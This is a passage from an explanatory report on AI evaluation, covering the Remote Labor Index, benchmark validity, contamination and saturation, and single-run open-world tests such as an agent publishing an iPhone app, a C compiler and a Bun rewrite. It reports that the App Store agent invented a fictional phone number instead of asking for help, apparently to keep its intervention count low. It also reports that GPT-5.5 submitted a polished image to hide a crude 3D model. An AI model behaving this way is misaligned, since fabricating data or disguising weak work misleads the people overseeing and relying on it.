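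Some of the improvement came from better harnesses, the software around the model. In the summer tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A separate "critic" agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The center says the critic improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Comparing Manus with Fable 5 therefore measures progress in both models and harnesses.

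The 41.3% success rate should be compared with a human score below 100%, because a second professional would sometimes produce worse work than the first. However, a client who hires an agent has to find out which projects succeeded, and checking an architect's floor plan, for example, takes time and some expertise.

### What the freelance index leaves out

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) lists some kinds of remote work that its test does not cover. The test leaves out tutoring because it depends on interaction with the client, and project management because it depends on working with a team. It also excludes all work that must be done on site, such as nursing and plumbing.

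Even for an architect or an animator, the index covers only part of the job. Each project begins with a written brief and ends with a set of files. Someone has already found the client, agreed on a price and decided what the client needs, and the client doesn't change their mind halfway through. Passing every project therefore wouldn't show that an AI could handle those parts of the job. The index also gives a $50 job the same weight as one worth thousands of dollars, so 41.3% of projects may account for a different share of the money.

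Task length predicts difficulty in software, where METR uses it, but these results also show that it does not do so across this wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety knew how long each project had taken the professional, and agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models finish in minutes some programming and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or play-testing a fast game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

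### Three ways for a score to mislead

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks. The criticisms include poor construct validity, contamination and the gaming of results.

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. The Center for AI Safety had trouble with this when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four older models until the judge passed about 3% of their projects, as the human evaluators had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

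For one bathroom design, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do poorly. The AI judge was meant to measure whether a client would accept the work, but its scores partly measured whether the work looked acceptable. It still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress, but its pass rates were far too high.

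Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, describe a check in which the programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from a programming contest site. It solved all ten that dated from before its training data ended, and none of the ten recent ones. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a large difference. A benchmark made of the older problems would have greatly overstated how well GPT-4 could solve new ones. Private questions reduce this risk. TRT Haber reports that Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its index from 20% to 45% over the same series of updates.

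A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath's fourth tier contains research-level mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on it in early 2026, while Fable 5 reached 88%. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Even a much better model could gain at most 2.4 points over Astra. A saturated benchmark is still good evidence that models can do what it tests, but a harder one is needed to find out where they fail.

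### The case for shared tests

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the alternatives are worse. Companies choose different tasks for their demonstrations, so nobody can compare the results. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, and anyone with access can repeat the test. Eriksson and colleagues, who are mostly critical of benchmarks, note that developers value them as a fairly quick and cheap way to compare models, track progress and find weaknesses. Shared tests can also expose failures that demonstrations don't show. In October 2025, companies could show many impressive AI designs, but the best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed on 97.5% of real projects.

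Benchmark scores also agree with evidence from elsewhere. Ho and colleagues compared their merged scale with METR's time horizons, which METR had measured in a different way. They used about 60% of the shared models to find a formula,

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-4 the formula gives 3.8 minutes, close to METR's estimate of four. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it gives 37 minutes, whereas METR measured about 55. The formula gets the rough size of the horizon right without being exact.

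The defenders are right that the gains are real, and the evidence is even stronger for FrontierMath. In the year that models went from failing most of its hardest problems to solving nearly all of them, they also proved major conjectures. Contamination may have inflated particular scores, but it cannot explain those proofs, which no training data could have contained.

Scores on a shared test are comparable only if the conditions are the same. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which another model had replaced Fable. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, its score on all 122 could have been anywhere from 46% to 54%.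 In that case, the excluded tasks probably would not have reversed the result, but they could have made the gap much smaller or larger.

### Uneven abilities

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at hard tasks and fail at easier ones. Governments commissioned the report after a 2023 summit, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict performance in real use. GPT-6 Astra's capabilities are clearly uneven, as it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index. Its mathematics score would have been a very poor guide to its value as a freelance designer.

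The report, published in February 2026, lists three weaknesses: counting objects in an image, spatial reasoning, and recovering from a simple mistake in a long task. Later results differ across the three.

Counting has held up as a weakness, since models still often miscounted in both HumanSightBench and Humanity's First Exam.

Spatial reasoning is still a common source of errors in Humanity's First Exam, but models are improving at it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated test in which a model controls two robot arms from camera images, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

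The report's claim about longer work is now its most outdated. It said agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take humans up to about half an hour, but within the same month METR measured a time horizon of over 14 hours at a 50% success rate. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that suggest one reason for the improvement. Early mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answer without first reasoning at length, but Qwen3's accuracy in its reasoning mode stayed fairly stable even after 100 turns.

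Recovering from an error also requires noticing it, which is still harder when the error is a matter of taste. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famous literature course. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was childish. Fable noticed none of the problems itself, but corrected each within minutes once he pointed it out. Mollick says the remaining unevenness is no longer mostly about simple mistakes, which makes it harder to describe. It is also harder to benchmark, because graders can't check whether a website is dull by comparing it with a correct answer.

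### "General" usually means on a computer

Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but only by a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He says the definition excludes the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

The large test batteries have nearly the same restriction, though their papers are often less clear about it. METR's tasks are in software and research, and the Remote Labor Index covers only work that can be done remotely. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body it controls. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

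Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 has results from 14 tests, in fields from programming and finance to cybersecurity and protein design. Only one, RoboDojo, involves robots, which are simulated, and Anthropic ran that test itself. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes the company's statement that Fable did better on RoboDojo than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. That is impressive for a model that also writes software and analyses company accounts. For real robots, the launch offered a video of Fable controlling machines as they solved a puzzle cube, unscrewed a bottle cap and drew a picture, without saying how many attempts were made.

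Batteries neglect physical work partly because it takes so long to test. A company can run thousands of coding tasks overnight, whereas the RoboColosseum test took its operators six weeks. Even the strongest general-purpose models failed the great majority of its tasks. If a merged index weighted such tests as heavily as coding and mathematics, the leading models would look considerably less general.

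## Documented single runs on long real-world tasks

Many long projects have no automatic score and cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so researchers often run them once and describe what happened. The result can look like a showcase demonstration, with a single success written up by the people who arranged it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get proper evidence from such runs. In what the paper calls an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting, and researchers closely study what it did.

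### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues compare evaluations on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many connected steps |
| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
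| Human intervention | People only set up the test | People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | One average score | Close study of the agent's logs |

No single dimension determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include Claude playing Pokémon, even though the game is a sealed environment, because it was one long task that people judged by watching how the model played.

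They argue that benchmarks can either overstate or understate an agent's ability. They can overstate it because any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on. Automatic scoring can also miss what matters in practice. For example, software maintainers would reject many solutions that pass SWE-bench's coding tests.

A benchmark can understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. In a single run, a person can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent carry on, which would be impractical across hundreds of tasks. Benchmarks also rarely show what an agent could do with a budget of $20,000 per task, because running 500 tasks would then cost $10 million for each model.

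Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that open-world evaluations have their own problems. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, partly because the internet changes and an agent may find help there that did not exist a year earlier. Judging the result often takes an expert's time. The logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so even a careful review may miss something. If people help the agent, it is harder to tell how much it did by itself.

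### An app on the App Store

The researchers started a series of such evaluations called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In the first, an agent had to develop an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They asked for a simple app because they were more interested in the bureaucracy of publishing than in the programming. A developer has to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online, fill in compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers.

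The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that can use a browser and work for days. It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for help, though it could ask about things like CAPTCHAs. The run would succeed if the app appeared on the App Store.

They first did two dry runs, which stopped before contacting Apple's submission system, and fixed several problems the runs revealed. Setting everything up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

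In the full run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish its privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or to the setup. For example, Apple stops software from clicking on sensitive dialogs such as two-factor login requests, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The researchers acknowledge that not blaming the agent for the crash was a judgement call. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details the team had already given it. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and used that to continue.

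The agent also entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction on Apple's form instead of asking the team for a real one. Nobody noticed the mistake until a later review of the logs. The agent may have done this because it knew the researchers were counting its requests for help. A low intervention count can therefore be misleading, since an agent can make up information instead of asking for it.

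The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of this went on developing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on checking for a reply from Apple, which the agent did every five minutes. The essay version of the paper, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, notes that OpenClaw's default is every 30 minutes. Partway through the wait, the agent began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had asked it to save money. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

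The app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot in its App Store listing has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so approval is only a rough sign of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the run did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

### Two research papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the second CRUX experiment, which tested agents on one research question from each of two papers by other researchers. The papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not have found the answers online or in its training data. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 in model fees to produce its own paper, which one of the original paper's authors then graded. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow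 evaluation.

Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, did nearly all of the engineering. It debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. In a survey before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers it asked for feedback found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its claims. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

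The team intervened three times, to work around a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline from five days to the full six, and to ask for a more readable draft. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex. That agent found more realistic data but also failed to make a novel contribution. It had the opposite budget problem, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

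This is weak evidence about what agents cannot do. The researchers titled their short account *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a general claim that two papers can't establish, although they call the findings tentative in the text. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for thinking runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, which could have affected how they designed the test and interpreted the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

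The logs add to the grades by showing that the agents still had time, money and working tools when they settled for weak results, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much. Other researchers can also use such records to study new questions. *Transect* (2026), for example, analyses how the agent in one of the shadow evaluations used its computing budget and how its subagents coordinated.

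### A game, a shop and some large programs

Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten earlier open-world evaluations. Five of them show how much the time, cost and human involvement can vary.

| Run | Time | Cost | Human role | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude plays Pokémon (2025) | Weeks | Not disclosed | Setup only | Stuck in one area for about 80 hours |
| Claude runs an office shop (from 2025) | Weeks | Not disclosed | Monitoring | Early losses; customers could trick it into giving away stock |
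| Cursor's web browser (2026) | 1 week | $10,000–50,000 | Setup only | Far from production quality |
| Anthropic's C compiler (2026) | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | Monitoring | Inefficient output; fixes broke other features |
| Cloudflare's version of Next.js, a web framework (2026) | About 1 week | About $1,100 | Collaboration | Security weaknesses |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red, a game most children can finish in about 25 hours, on a livestream with fairly little help from its harness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the closely related Pokémon Blue a few months later, but its harness provided other aids, including a map of the areas it had explored. The two livestreams are therefore weak evidence of which model was better at the game.

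Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the shop as a joint project. Claude managed the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. At first it lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. With newer models the shop made a profit every week, but staff of The Wall Street Journal still talked Claude into giving products away. Like KataGo, the shop did well in ordinary conditions but badly against people looking for a weakness. Andon Labs has since given a Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it can hire people.

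Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write from scratch a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can carry out. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

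Carlini did more than monitor the agents. He put most of his effort into designing the tests and the harness. When all 16 agents kept getting stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a new test system that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, so that each agent could work on different files. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim that the agents worked without human intervention.

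Carlini was open about the compiler's faults. It still needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and he made the demonstration video with GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Even at its best settings, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisation switched off. Users soon complained that it could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program, without extra setup. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

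Later in 2026, agents converted Bun, a tool people already relied on to run JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to do this. The conversion took 11 days, and Sumner thinks a small team would have needed a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand.

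Sumner spent about three hours planning the conversion with Claude and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within two minutes of the full run starting, the agents were interfering with one another's work, so he had the instructions changed. He monitored the process for most of the 11 days, while separate copies of Claude looked for bugs in every change. None of the converted code worked at first, so the agents fixed the compiler errors, got individual commands running and worked through Bun's existing tests. The new code stays close to the original by design, so some of it still bypasses Rust's safety checks and needs to be cleaned up later.

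Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but outsiders can check part of his account. He writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) supports this account, having examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that was not yet publicly available.

Agents working on Bun and the C compiler could use thorough automatic tests to find their mistakes, but the research papers had no such tests. Bun's tests made about a million checks. Its conversion is strong evidence that agents can rewrite a large program that has good tests, but much weaker evidence about projects where someone must first decide what a good result would be.

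### Six recommendations and the C compiler

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations. Carlini's article on the C compiler predates these recommendations, but comparing it with them helps show what they would add to an already detailed report.

| Recommendation | What Carlini reports | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| State which ability the run measures and what a success would imply | He wanted to find the limits of what agent teams could build, and he lists the compiler's faults. Kapoor and colleagues think he should have distinguished more clearly between long autonomous work and usable software. | Mostly |
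| Record when, why and how people intervened | He describes several changes to the tests and harness, but gives no full list or dates. | Partly |
| Analyse the agents' logs and release them | He describes how the agents behaved and provides the code with its history of changes, but not the session logs. | Partly |
| Monitor the agents' actions automatically during the run | Automatic tests checked the code, but he mentions no monitor for other actions. The agents had no internet access, which limited the harm they could do. | Partly |
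| Do dry runs first | He had tried the same project with earlier Claude models, though he was still changing the test system late in the final run. | Mostly |
| Report the cost | He gives the price and the number of tokens, but not his own working hours. | Mostly |

The most important omission is a record of interventions. Carlini's main claim is that agents can work for a long time without human supervision, and readers can't judge how far this is true without knowing how often he had to redesign the tests. The missing logs matter for the same reason. The lack of a monitor is less serious for a compiler than it would be for an agent that sends emails or spends money.

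The App Store run did not meet every recommendation either. The researchers checked on the agent once a day, and an automatic monitor might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it.

In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) propose a more general standard, a questionnaire of 27 questions, some mandatory, in five sections: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is. They fill it in for three well-known benchmarks. On the sheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they warn that the tests are public, so models may have trained on them, and that the benchmark does not assess whether code is good enough for production.

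A factsheet could also improve an ordinary showcase. If Google had filled one in for its 2023 Gemini video, it would have had to list still images and written prompts as the inputs, and few viewers would then have thought they were watching a live conversation. But Bordes and colleagues designed the questionnaire to describe a method that people use many times. A one-off demonstration also needs a record of what happened in that run, such as when a person helped or how many earlier attempts failed, and the questionnaire has no section for this.

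### What one run is enough for

A single run can neither rank systems nor establish a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ from each other, and that one success may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. The App Store run is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. That bound assumes that the researchers would have published a failure, which they probably would have, since they published the negative results of their second experiment.

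The researchers reply that some decisions depend only on whether something is feasible. If the agent's true success rate is 5%, a spammer paying $25 per submission would spend about $500 for each app Apple accepted, plus the cost of checking for replies, which a simpler program could do almost for free. The eight hours of setup would happen only once. Apple therefore had reason to prepare for large numbers of such apps even if most attempts fail. The researchers told the company about their result four weeks before publishing it.

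This is a good reply when the concern is misuse or a capability that may soon become common. It doesn't help a small business that wants an agent to publish its only app, because the business needs to know how often the agent fails and what mistakes it makes when it succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates for a given budget where researchers can afford the extra runs. Ten App Store runs would have cost about $10,000, half the cost of the compiler, but even ten successes would have raised the lower bound on the success rate only to 74%.

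Repeating a task with each new model can also reveal a trend. Carlini gave the compiler project to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 then produced one that could build Linux. Luck could explain any one of these results, but it is less likely to explain steady improvement across several models. The trend also gave some warning of the much larger Bun conversion that followed within months.
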